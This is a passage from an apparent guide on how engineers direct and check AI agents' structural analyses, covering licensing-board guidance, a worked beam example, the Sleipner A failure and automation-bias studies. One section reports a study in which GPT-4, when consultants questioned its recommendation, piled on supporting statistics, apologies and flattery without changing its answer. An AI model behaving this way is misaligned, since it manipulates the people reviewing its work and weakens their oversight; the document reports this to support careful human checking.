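A month after North Carolina approved its guidelines, delegates at the NCEES annual meeting adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI, as NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reports. The statement describes AI as a tool that assists professional judgement but does not replace it. Engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must oversee and validate "all critical processes". They must check AI outputs independently before acting on them. The results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data sources and assumptions. The statement also covers training, privacy and bias.

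It is less useful than the North Carolina guidelines to an engineer deciding how closely to direct an agent. It does not specify which processes are critical or call for her to be able to reproduce anything. Its discussion of responsible charge covers responsibility, competence and validation, but omits NSPE's point that she must be involved from the beginning.

The statement is the official position of NCEES, but it does not bind individual engineers. NCEES publishes a separate model law and model rules for states to enact, and in 6.10 it urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules on AI. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to licence holders, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors says it is prudent to share the statement but that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule. Ignoring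 the statement therefore does not by itself break an Idaho rule, though a lawyer may still cite it in a negligence case as evidence of what competent engineers now do.

### What boards have punished so far

No engineering board in the United States or Canada appears to have published a decision in 2025 or 2026 that disciplines anyone for AI-assisted work, but US lawyers have been disciplined for it. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*, reports that the US patent office publicly reprimanded a patent attorney in August 2026 for filing a chart with citations that generative AI had invented. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), the US Board of Immigration Appeals suspended an attorney for six months after a federal court had suspended him over a brief containing AI hallucinations and false statements about his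 use of AI.

A wrong support in a structural model can stay hidden for years, whereas an invented citation is easy to expose by looking it up. Engineering boards can punish someone for sealing unsupervised work without mentioning AI. EIN Presswire's *The Nevada Connection* (2019) describes an engineer who was asked to stamp documents for a timber structure at the Oklahoma City Zoo. He signed the cover sheet of the calculations the same day and sealed it the next. He admitted that he had not personally supervised how the documents were prepared for this and four other projects. He had also helped an unlicensed firm to practise, so supervision was not the only issue, but his admission would be much the same if software had done the calculations.

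Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Decision of the Discipline Committee* (2025) describes an even closer case from British Columbia. One allegation was that an engineer had relied on an unregistered and unsupervised person for calculations in Abaqus, a finite element program that the engineer was not proficient in. The panel found professional misconduct and incompetence in the case. An engineer who lets an AI agent run a program she could not run herself would be open to a similar complaint. The lack of AI cases is therefore weak evidence that engineers are supervising AI well.

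### How far AI resembles an intern

In Case 24-2 the Board compared directing AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the result only when she understands it and it meets her own standards. The comparison is attractive because most senior engineers already know how to supervise a junior, but it depends on assumptions about interns, some of which fit AI better than others.

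Instruction is the part of supervision that carries over best to AI. The British Columbia guide recommends giving an inexperienced subordinate small, well-defined tasks with clear boundaries, and this suits an AI agent too. But an intern also learns a good deal that nobody writes down, and may hear over lunch, for example, that the council drives a small tractor over the footbridge to mow the far side. An AI system has only what it is given or can look up, so the engineer has to put more in writing.

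An engineer can question an AI system as they would an intern and get an articulate answer, but the answer may not describe how the system reached its result. People also invent reasons afterwards, though an intern can usually remember which site report a number came from. The engineer should therefore ask the AI system for evidence, such as the input file, the log, or the page of the site report, rather than for an explanation. A well-built agent may be easier to supervise than an intern in this respect, because it logs every step and few interns do.

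It is more doubtful that an AI system learns from supervision as a person does. The British Columbia guide allows supervision to become lighter as a subordinate gains experience, but doesn't allow it to stop. That makes sense for a person, because the technician who did good work last year is the same technician this year. An engineer's corrections in one conversation usually don't change the underlying language model. Some systems, including the one Wilke tested on a bracket, store corrections for later use. But a supplier can replace the model without the engineer noticing, and her good experience with the old one may then be a poor guide to the new one. After an update, she should supervise the model as closely as she would a new recruit.

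The comparison with an intern is weakest on admitting doubt. A good intern who is unsure of a water level will probably mention it, or at least look uneasy when the engineer asks. Some interns hide their doubts, so the guide treats it as unacceptable to assume that all is well because a subordinate has reported no problems, even when the two have worked together for more than 15 years. An AI system can also express doubt, especially when asked, but the engineer needs to know whether that doubt matches its actual errors. In Wilke's test, it did not match, as half the dimensions fell outside the agents' own error band. The test covered only one bracket, but it is a good reason not to take an AI system's confidence at face value.

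On paper, an engineer's accountability looks the same whether she delegates work to an intern or to an AI system. In British Columbia she takes professional responsibility for her subordinates' engineering decisions, and in North Carolina she keeps complete responsibility however much of the work AI did. But an intern who wants to keep her job and get her own licence has a reason to check her figures again before she hands them over. An AI system has no job or licence at stake, so the engineer cannot count on that extra check.

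The comparison therefore sets a minimum. An AI system's plans, like an intern's, need more than a cursory look. But the comparison can mislead engineers about when to check. The guide suggests daily check-ins with an inexperienced subordinate, and Wilke's agents finished their job in 22 minutes. An engineer who checked once a day would see only the final version, and would be back to reviewing work after it was done. With an agent, she has to schedule her checks around particular decisions rather than set times.

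### Directing an agent step by step

For the structural model of the footbridge, an engineer could meet these requirements in four steps.

1. She writes down the constraints before the agent starts. These include the crowd load, the design code, the drawings to use and the way the girders rest on their supports. She also lists the choices that the agent may not make alone, and tells it to stop if an input is missing. The British Columbia guide recommends the same for a human subordinate, whose authority and limits the engineer should settle at the outset.

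2. She sets hold points, which are stages where the agent must wait until she lets it continue. One could come after it has read the dimensions from the drawings, another once it has placed the supports and loads, and another after the first results. The agent should also wait before it changes a method or loosens a tolerance. An instruction to wait may fail, so it is safer to withhold access to the next program until she has approved the previous stage. Each stop may take only minutes.

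3. She challenges the choices that could change her decision, and records what happened. An entry might read: "Girder ends clamped in the model. Agent took this from a photograph. Drawing shows bearings. Corrected and rerun." The guide requires supervision records to include the concerns that people raised, how they dealt with them and any corrective action. In North Carolina such a log would also help her prove that she was in responsible charge. If a long job produces no challenges at all, her firm should ask whether she was really reviewing it.

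4. She keeps the authority to reject the work, and enough time to use it. That authority is worth little if the fee and the deadline assume that the agent's first model will do, so the schedule needs room for her to build the model conventionally. She must also limit how many agents she directs at once. In one of the guide's examples, a senior geoscientist tells his managers that he can't properly supervise any more people, and suggests that the firm hire more staff or turn work away. An engineer who can start twenty agents in an afternoon will reach that limit much sooner.

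## Checking an AI-produced analysis

An engineer who has directed an AI agent closely still has to find out whether its result is right. She needs several technical checks, because each can reveal only certain kinds of error. A single beam can illustrate how the checks differ.

### A beam with the wrong supports

Suppose a beam of length L = 8 metres carries a load of w = 20 kilonewtons per metre. Its ends rest on pins, which let them rotate, so the largest bending moment is at the middle. It equals w × L² ÷ 8 = 20 × 64 ÷ 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres. An AI agent misreads the drawing and builds a model with rigidly fixed ends. In that model the largest moment is at the ends and equals w × L² ÷ 12 = 107 kilonewton-metres, which is a third too low.

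The sag at the middle is 5 × w × L⁴ ÷ (384 × E × I) for pinned ends, where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. The formula for fixed ends is the same without the 5. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its model wrongly assumes fixed ends and so gives one fifth of the true sag.

Suppose the beam can resist a bending moment of 130 kilonewton-metres and is allowed to sag by up to 22 millimetres. The agent reports a moment of 107 kilonewton-metres and a sag of 17 millimetres, so the beam seems to pass both checks. The real beam would have to resist 160 kilonewton-metres and would sag by 85 millimetres, so it fails both.

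| Check | Does it reveal the wrong supports? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and units | No | The span and the load are correct |
| Assumptions | Yes, if the engineer compares the supports with the drawing | The drawing shows pins |
| Known-answer test | Usually not | The software solves a fixed-ended beam correctly |
| Independent estimate | Yes, if she chooses the supports herself | She gets 160, not 107 |
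| Changed inputs | Only if she changes the supports | Doubling the load doubles the moment in either model |
| Code compliance | No | 107 is below the limit of 130 |
| Repeat runs | Only if the agent sometimes chooses pins | Runs that repeat the mistake agree with one another |

The mistake could be worse in a concrete beam, because the designer puts steel bars where the model shows tension. With the model's fixed ends, the calculated moment at the middle is only w × L² ÷ 24 = 53 kilonewton-metres, a third of the true figure. The designer would put most of the steel in the top of the beam near its ends, where the real beam hardly bends.

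### Inputs, units and assumptions

The engineer should compare each important input with its original source, such as the drawing or the laboratory sheet. Checking it against the agent's report would not catch an error, because the report repeats whatever number the agent used.

Some unit errors are easy to notice. If a program expects newtons per millimetre and the agent enters a value in newtons per metre, the load is a thousand times too large and the results are absurd. Smaller errors are more dangerous because the results can look reasonable. For example, structural codes tell engineers to multiply expected loads by a safety factor, often around 1.5, and an agent may take a load from a report without checking whether it already includes that factor. If the agent then applies the factor twice or omits it, the load will be wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

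Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Checks of Engineering and Geoscience Work* lists input requirements and input data as separate things to check. The distinction is useful because an agent might correctly copy a floor load from a brief for an office after the client has decided to build a library instead.

The engineer can ask the agent to list its assumptions with a source for each. That list may omit assumptions the agent did not identify as such, so she should write her own first. For a beam, hers would include the supports, the connections, the material, the loads and anything the structural model leaves out. She then checks each item against the model itself. If the model has fixed ends but the drawing shows pins, she has found an error without calculating anything.

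### Tests with known answers

PEGNL requires engineers to take reasonable steps to verify that an AI tool works reliably for the task. At a minimum, they should test it on problems with known answers, check how sensitive it is to changes in its inputs, look for unusual cases where it fails, and document what they did.

For documented checks, Engineers and Geoscientists BC advises engineers to validate design software from time to time against a textbook exercise, a past project or a hand calculation, and to log the date, who did the check and any correction. For an AI tool, they may also need to note its make and version, run a range of test cases, and record the inputs and outputs.

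The agent in the example went wrong in reading a drawing, so a good test would start with drawings from old projects for which the firm already has sound structural models. One drawing should leave out the supports, to see whether the agent asks about them or invents them. A textbook beam problem would be a poorer test because it would state whether the ends are fixed or pinned, and the agent would solve it correctly. If the firm does use published problems, it should change the numbers, since the answers may be in the language model's training data.

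PEGNL also sets out the evidence that engineers and firms must be able to produce, which depends on the type of tool:

| Subject | Model that the firm built itself | Tool built on a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the data came from and how the firm selected them | The quality of any documents the tool retrieves, since developers rarely disclose training data |
| Reliability | The steps taken to check the data and the outputs | A reputable provider that publishes the tool's limitations and known biases, and reasons why the tool suits the work |
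| Oversight | How a qualified professional reviewed and applied the results | The same, with more human review and more independent verification to make up for what the provider does not disclose |

A firm that writes its own agent around a commercial language model fits partly into both columns and would be wise to keep both kinds of evidence. If someone complains about the work, an engineer cannot defend herself by blaming the software, and PEGNL's complaints committee will consider the evidence in proportion to the type of tool.

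The last row matters most for a language model. Even if a provider is reputable and candid about its product's limits, the agent can still put the wrong supports on a beam. PEGNL also lists compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 among the minimum steps, which is odd because that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a tool's answers are correct.

PEGNL's rule on outputs is better, but its wording allows engineers to rely on judgement alone. They must verify AI-generated designs and calculations independently "using traditional methods or professional judgment". An engineer using only judgement might read the report, find 107 kilonewton-metres plausible for an 8-metre beam, and approve it. For structural design and other high-risk work, PEGNL separately requires safeguards, and gives manual checks and redundancy as examples. It is safer to read the rule as requiring a calculation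 whenever an error could hurt someone.

### An independent estimate

The estimate can be rough, as long as the engineer makes it from her own reading of the drawing. She should make it before looking at the AI's answer, because people tend to accept a machine's output once they have seen it. For the beam, one line of arithmetic gives 160. Even an estimate 10% off would show that 107 needs explaining.

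If she doesn't know how rigid the supports are, she can calculate both extremes. Pinned ends give the largest possible moment at the middle, 160, and fixed ends give the largest at the ends, 107. A beam strong enough for both moments is safe for any support rigidity in between, but it uses some extra material.

She also has to know which errors an estimate can reveal. If both ends of this beam are alike, statics requires the moments at the end and at the middle to add up to w × L² ÷ 8, however rigid the supports are. In the agent's model they are 107 and 53, which add up to the required 160. The wrong model passes because this kind of check exposes errors in calculation, and the agent made none.

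The same thing happened with the steel bracket that Wilke's agents analysed from a photograph. One agent calculated the bending stress by hand, and its result matched the finite element model's. Both figures depended on the same wrong estimate of the steel's thickness, so the match was good evidence that the program had solved the equations properly, but not that the thickness was right.

### Changed inputs, design codes and repeat runs

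In a sensitivity check, the engineer changes one input at a time and predicts the effect before she runs the model. Doubling a beam's span, for example, should multiply the moment by four and the sag by sixteen. If it doesn't, something in the model is wrong or at least needs an explanation.

Correct behaviour is weaker evidence that a model is right. When Wilke's agents raised the load on the bracket by half, the stress and deflection correctly rose by half, although the arm in the model was 25 millimetres too short. Changing an assumption is more informative. When the agents held the whole back of the bracket rigid instead of only its screw holes, the highest stress fell by 52%, from 1,651 megapascals to 799. For the beam, changing the supports raises the moment from 107 to 160, past the limit of 130. The engineer then knows that the beam's safety depends on the connections and has a good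 reason to check the drawing again.

An engineer can also vary the mesh. With a coarser mesh, the highest calculated stress in the bracket fell from 1,651 to 1,166 megapascals. This peak was at the edge of a support, where the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements get smaller, so Wilke did not use it to judge the design. An engineer who took the number straight from a report would be relying on a value that depends largely on element size.

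Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns that small changes in the input can cause unexpectedly large changes in an AI system's output. The engineer can test a language model for this by rewording the request or reordering the documents, then checking that the supports in its analysis stay the same.

A code compliance check compares the calculated forces with the limits in a design code. It doesn't test whether those forces are correct, so a beam can pass even if they are wrong. The engineer should also confirm in the design code that each cited clause exists and applies, since an AI system can cite clauses that don't exist.

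An engineer can easily rerun an AI agent's analysis. She starts afresh with the same request and compares the structural models as well as the final numbers. If some runs give 107 and others 160, she learns that the agent is guessing at the supports. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because an agent that chooses fixed ends 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of choosing them in every one of five independent runs. If fixed ends are wrong, taking the majority answer would usually discard the few runs that were right.

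### The loss of Sleipner A

The best-known failure of this kind of checking long predates language models. On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. The base began taking on water, imploded as it went down, and sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

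The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with sea water, whose pressure broke one of their walls. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reports the findings of Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company that had ordered the platform. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. Where the wall failed, their analysis gave only 53% of the correct shear force, which tends to slide one part of a wall past the next.

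Other accounts give slightly different figures for the shortfall. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, gives about 45%, and Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004) gives 43%. They agree on the cause, as did the builder's own investigation. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) adds that full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed the cause.

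The correct shear force takes one line to calculate. In NAFEMS's simplified version, the wall spans 5 metres between two identical joints, so each joint carries half the load, however stiff the joints are. The wall had to withstand the pressure of 70 metres of water, about 700 kilonewtons per square metre. A strip of wall one metre high therefore puts about 700 × 5 ÷ 2 = 1,750 kilonewtons on each joint. An engineer who had done this calculation and then saw about 930 kilonewtons in the computer output, 53% of the correct value, would have known that something was wrong. Statics alone is enough to find this error, unlike the one in the beam, because the calculated forces did not balance the water pressure.

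The figure was low mainly because the mesh was coarse and its elements were distorted. When NAFEMS analysed a similar mesh, it found a 48% error in the shear force even at the point where the program's stresses should be most accurate. It recommends first testing the element type on a problem with a known solution, and concludes that hand calculation "would have been sufficient" for this wall.

The hand calculation might still not have saved the platform. Statoil's investigators concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis and its steel bars were badly arranged. The design code was also at fault. To have a safety factor of 1.5, the wall had to hold until the water reached 105 metres. The code's formula predicted that it would hold until 120 metres, as Collins and colleagues explain, but it failed at about 65.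 An engineer with the right shear force could therefore still have checked the wall against the code and passed it. One can fairly claim only that the hand calculation would have exposed the faulty analysis and drawn attention to the wall. That might have been enough, since modest changes to the steel would have let the wall resist another 20 metres of water and survive the operation, though without the required margin.

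The designers manually checked the places their software picked out as critical. But because the software underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls. An engineer who asks an AI agent which parts of its analysis to check has the same problem. She can use its suggestions, but she should also check some places she has chosen herself.

Norwegian Contractors still had to deliver a platform, and correcting the computer analysis would take time, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from twenty years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure and most of it was standing. The replacement worked. Collins and colleagues conclude that engineers should always do hand calculations, however complex the structure or sophisticated the software.

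### Two checks that miss the same errors

Several people had looked at the Sleipner mesh before the accident. Wackers, who studies technology and is not an engineer, reconstructed the design from company documents and interviews. According to him, an outside verifier called Veritec was concerned about irregular elements. Two consultants then reviewed every irregular element and proposed corrections in some places. The team left the tricells alone because a software handbook accepted elements skewed by up to 45 degrees, and these were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. The designers of an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, had also used similar elements in the domes on top of its cells. The builder, Veritec and Statoil later checked the tricell mesh and passed it too.

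Wackers concludes that there was "NO ERROR", only reasonable decisions that looked wrong after the platform had sunk. He rejects a professor's remark that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the problem. His argument is persuasive about the mesh, which a competent reviewer could well have accepted, but less persuasive about the result, because anyone could have calculated the shear force without looking at the mesh. In his account, the reviewers focused on whether the elements had an acceptable shape, and more reviewers with the same handbook would probably have given the same answer.

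A second check helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that two checks each miss 20% of errors. If they are independent, the second misses 20% of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If errors that are hard for one are also hard for the other, the second might miss half of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 10%. If both miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 20%.

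A set of beam calculations might contain 100 errors, of which 80 are numbers copied wrongly from the drawings and 20 are wrong supports. If two people compare every number with the drawings but neither looks at the supports, both will find the 80 copying errors and miss the other 20. A third person who worked in the same way would find nothing new.

AI systems can easily produce estimates that look independent but aren't. Wilke's agents estimated the size of the bracket by three methods, using the hand as a scale, the proportions of the object and the dimensions of standard products. The three results agreed to within 25%, but all of them came from one photograph, and the agreed figures for the arm's length and thickness were both 17% too low. Giving agents separate roles may expose calculation errors that a single agent would miss, but not errors that come from a photograph they all share,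 so Wilke's claim that separate roles are enough is too broad.

A second check is most useful when it differs from the first in its source of information, its method and the person who does it. An engineer who goes to the site and looks at the beam's supports cannot repeat the agent's misreading of the drawing. A language model from another company may help a little, but it has probably learned from much of the same text and will usually be given the same drawing. A human reviewer can lose her independence just as easily if she reads the AI's report first. It is better to start her with the drawings and the client's brief, and to show her the report only after she has written down the supports, the loads and a rough answer.

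### Checking a sample of records

Consultants often use AI on thousands of small items, too many for anyone to check each one. Suppose a consultant has an AI system read 1,000 maintenance records and extract the cause of each breakdown. She checks the results for 60 randomly chosen records and finds no errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that 60 random records contain no error is about (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 5%. As many as about 50 of the 1,000 records could still be wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives nearly the same limit.

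This assumes she notices every error she looks at. If she notices only 70%, the chance of finding no errors becomes (1 − 0.7 × p)⁶⁰, and the upper bound rises to about 7%, or 70 wrong records. To bring the bound down to 1%, she would have to check about 260 of the 1,000 records if she noticed every error, and about 370 if she noticed 70%.

The size of the whole set makes little difference. If she checked 60 of 40,000 responses to a public consultation and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 5%, or 2,000 responses. The same arithmetic applies to known-answer tests, so an agent that solves all 20 test problems could still fail on about 14% of similar problems.

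The bound is valid only for a random sample. The first 60 records may all come from one tidy depot, and 60 records chosen because they look odd don't represent the rest. Even a random sample gives little information about small groups. If one depot filled in 30 records by hand and the AI system misread them all, the overall error rate would be only 3%, but everything it reported about that depot would be wrong. PEGNL lists inconsistent performance across relevant conditions as something to check, which for this consultant means taking a separate sample of the handwritten records. She should also read every record in which a mistake could be serious, such as one describing a failed crane brake, and sample only the rest.

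She can measure what share of errors she notices by having a colleague plant 20 errors in copies of the records without telling her where they are. If she finds 14, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. At 46%, the bound on the error rate in the example would be nearly 11%. The planted errors should resemble the ones an AI system makes, because a consultant who spots every spelling mistake may still accept a plausible cause of failure that isn't in the record.

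## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

The rules on sealing and checking AI-assisted work rely on competent reviewers to find the errors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that gave practising engineers AI-produced calculations with known errors and counted how many they caught. The closest work on engineers is Enoiu's *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026), which presents an argument but no experiment. It warns that software engineers may let an AI agent decide how to test a program, then accept the tests as evidence without examining them properly. The existing experiments are mostly on consultants, doctors and members of the public, so applying their results to engineering takes some care.

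### Consultants who did worse with AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. They published the study in a journal in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

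About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as thinking up and marketing a new product. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Quality scores averaged 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone, and 5.86 with both GPT-4 and the overview.

The other half of the consultants got a business case that the researchers had chosen because it was too hard for GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that they had to combine a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue that mattered, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

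| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Average score for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across both AI groups, 65% of people were correct, 19 percentage points fewer than without AI. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, since each had only about 120 people, but the results show no sign that prompt training taught anyone when to doubt the answer. The group that was wrong most often would have looked better to a partner who judged the work by its speed and coherence.

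The researchers picked a case that AI would get wrong, so the 19 points don't measure how often AI misleads consultants. GPT-4 is also long out of date. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested newer models on 615 questions from business-school cases, and fewer than 7% of the questions were missed by every leading model. A current model might well solve the BCG case. But the 7% figure counts a question as solved if any of the models could answer it, and a consultant usually asks only one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of recent evidence, concludes that AI is still unreliable on long tasks and at judging its own certainty.

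Nobody appears to have repeated the BCG experiment with a current model. Better models should leave fewer errors for a reviewer to find, but she may also expect them less. If one output in 200 is seriously wrong and she reviews ten a week, she will see one about every 20 weeks, and she will learn from all the others that agreeing is safe.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers can test reviewers more easily, because they can show a doctor a scan whose correct reading they already know. Many of their experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for errors because a machine produced the answer.

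*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap overstates the harm somewhat, because the correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists. Radiologists would also stop trusting a real product fairly soon if it was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

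In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so they made the assessments slightly less accurate overall. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The rate would be higher if it covered only the assessments in which the AI was wrong, since the AI couldn't have misled anyone when it was right.

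*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. They switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

Doctors who use language models have the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial that found significant automation bias among doctors using a state-of-the-art language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. (The factor of ten probably refers to odds, since nobody who is already right half the time can be right ten times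 as often.)

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, but also four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answers and good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors probably weren't copying from it, but doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong statement.

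Expertise and a real stake in the outcome probably reduce automation bias but don't remove it, since the radiologists and the BCG consultants showed it even though they were also professionals doing familiar kinds of work.

Engineers may do better than these groups in some ways and worse in others. A radiologist judges an image largely by eye, whereas an engineer can recalculate a bending moment and prove that the AI's figure is wrong. The engineer also signs the result and may have days to check it. But a suggestion on a mammogram is a single category, while an AI agent's report can depend on hundreds of choices. And if a structure is built with a hidden error, the engineer may not find out for years, so she gets little feedback on her checking. The medical percentages therefore don't apply to engineering, though the effect is probably in the same direction.

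### How a wrong answer gets past a competent reader

Accepting an answer usually takes less effort than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Correcting an answer can take an engineer far more effort than accepting it, since rejecting an agent's structural model may mean spending two days rebuilding it.

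An engineer may also miss an error because she sees the agent's answer before making her own estimate. People tend to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the example of the wrongly supported beam, an engineer who had already read the agent's figure of 107 kilonewton-metres might look for a reason to lower her own estimate of 160, and she could nearly always find something to adjust in a rough calculation.

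Good prose also misleads reviewers. A person who wrote a clear report usually understood the problem, so a senior engineer could reasonably treat clarity as a sign of sound work. But a language model can write just as clearly about a beam with the wrong supports. The BCG coherence scores fit this explanation, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent writing makes automation bias worse.

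Asking the AI system to defend its answer can make errors harder to catch. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics supporting it, then apologies and flattery, without changing its conclusion.

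Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Newer models may indeed behave differently. His second objection is weaker if the task was like the case in the first BCG experiment, where 84% of consultants without AI reached the intended answer. Even if he is right on both points, an engineer learns more by checking the input file than by disputing the answer with the chatbot.

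People also notice problems while doing the work themselves. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student said that AI completes the task, so "you don't actually see the issues with that design". Someone drawing a connection by hand might find that a bolt doesn't fit, but a reviewer who gets the finished drawing has to think to check whether it does.

Reviewers may also miss errors because AI gives them more drafts to check. Suppose a firm issues 20 reports a month, 10% of its drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers with two hours for each draft miss one error in five. About 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4 faulty reports reach clients each month, or about five a year. With AI, the firm issues 100 reports a month and halves the error rate to 5%, but the same reviewers now have only 24 minutes for each draft and miss two errors in five. Clients then receive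 100 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 faulty reports a month, or 24 a year. Each report still has a 2% chance of being faulty, so no single client is worse off, but the public is exposed to five times as many faulty designs.

### When a person and AI do better together

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model helped 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher on these cases than the doctors without it.

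This result is a serious problem for the idea that human review always adds safety. But it comes from an old model and tidy written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which doctors' results improved modestly, and other work in which training in AI or a more collaborative way of working seemed to help more.

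There is less direct evidence than one might expect that a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. The BCG experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone. It does show that dividing the work well helps, since a firm that used GPT-4 for the 18 product tasks but not for the difficult case would have done better than one that always used it or one that never did. However, it is hard to know in advance which tasks GPT-4 will help with and which it will make worse.

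In the pathology study, experts switched from their own answer to the AI system's in 67 assessments. Their own answer had been right in 38 of these and the AI system's in the other 29, so after switching they were right in only 29. An expert who could always tell which answer was right would have got all 67. These figures exaggerate the possible gain because they cover only the cases in which the experts gave way, but they show that the experts and the AI system made different mistakes.

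Engineering has one suggestive example, the floating wind foundation by Yu and colleagues. The AI system's search apparently saved steel and the certifier's questions led to revisions, but this is a single case rather than an experiment.

### Remedies with some evidence

The most promising remedy is for the reviewer to write down her own estimate before she sees the AI's. The reasoning is good, but there is little direct evidence. The pathology experts all estimated first, so we can't tell from the study how they would have done without estimating first, and they still gave up 38 right answers. However, they were judging percentages by eye and had little to support their first answers. An engineer who has written out a formula can find the step where her figure and the AI's diverge, and she should do that before changing either.

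*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making people think about an AI-generated writing plan before they accept it. The researchers planted errors in three of the five projects. Some methods led people to accept fewer faulty drafts than others, but not every difference was statistically significant. Participants generally judged the faulty projects less accurately than the sound ones. A firm that adds a box for the engineer to tick before sealing should not expect it to help much, especially if she can tick it without opening the calculations.

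A firm can plant errors to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure how many they find. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people relied on AI less after seeing more of its errors, though a reviewer who relies on AI less may just reject more good work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and suppliers' demonstrations also tend to show correct output. It would therefore help to plant errors in an engineer's first week with a new tool. The firm should plant them in copies of the work, so that any she misses do not get built.

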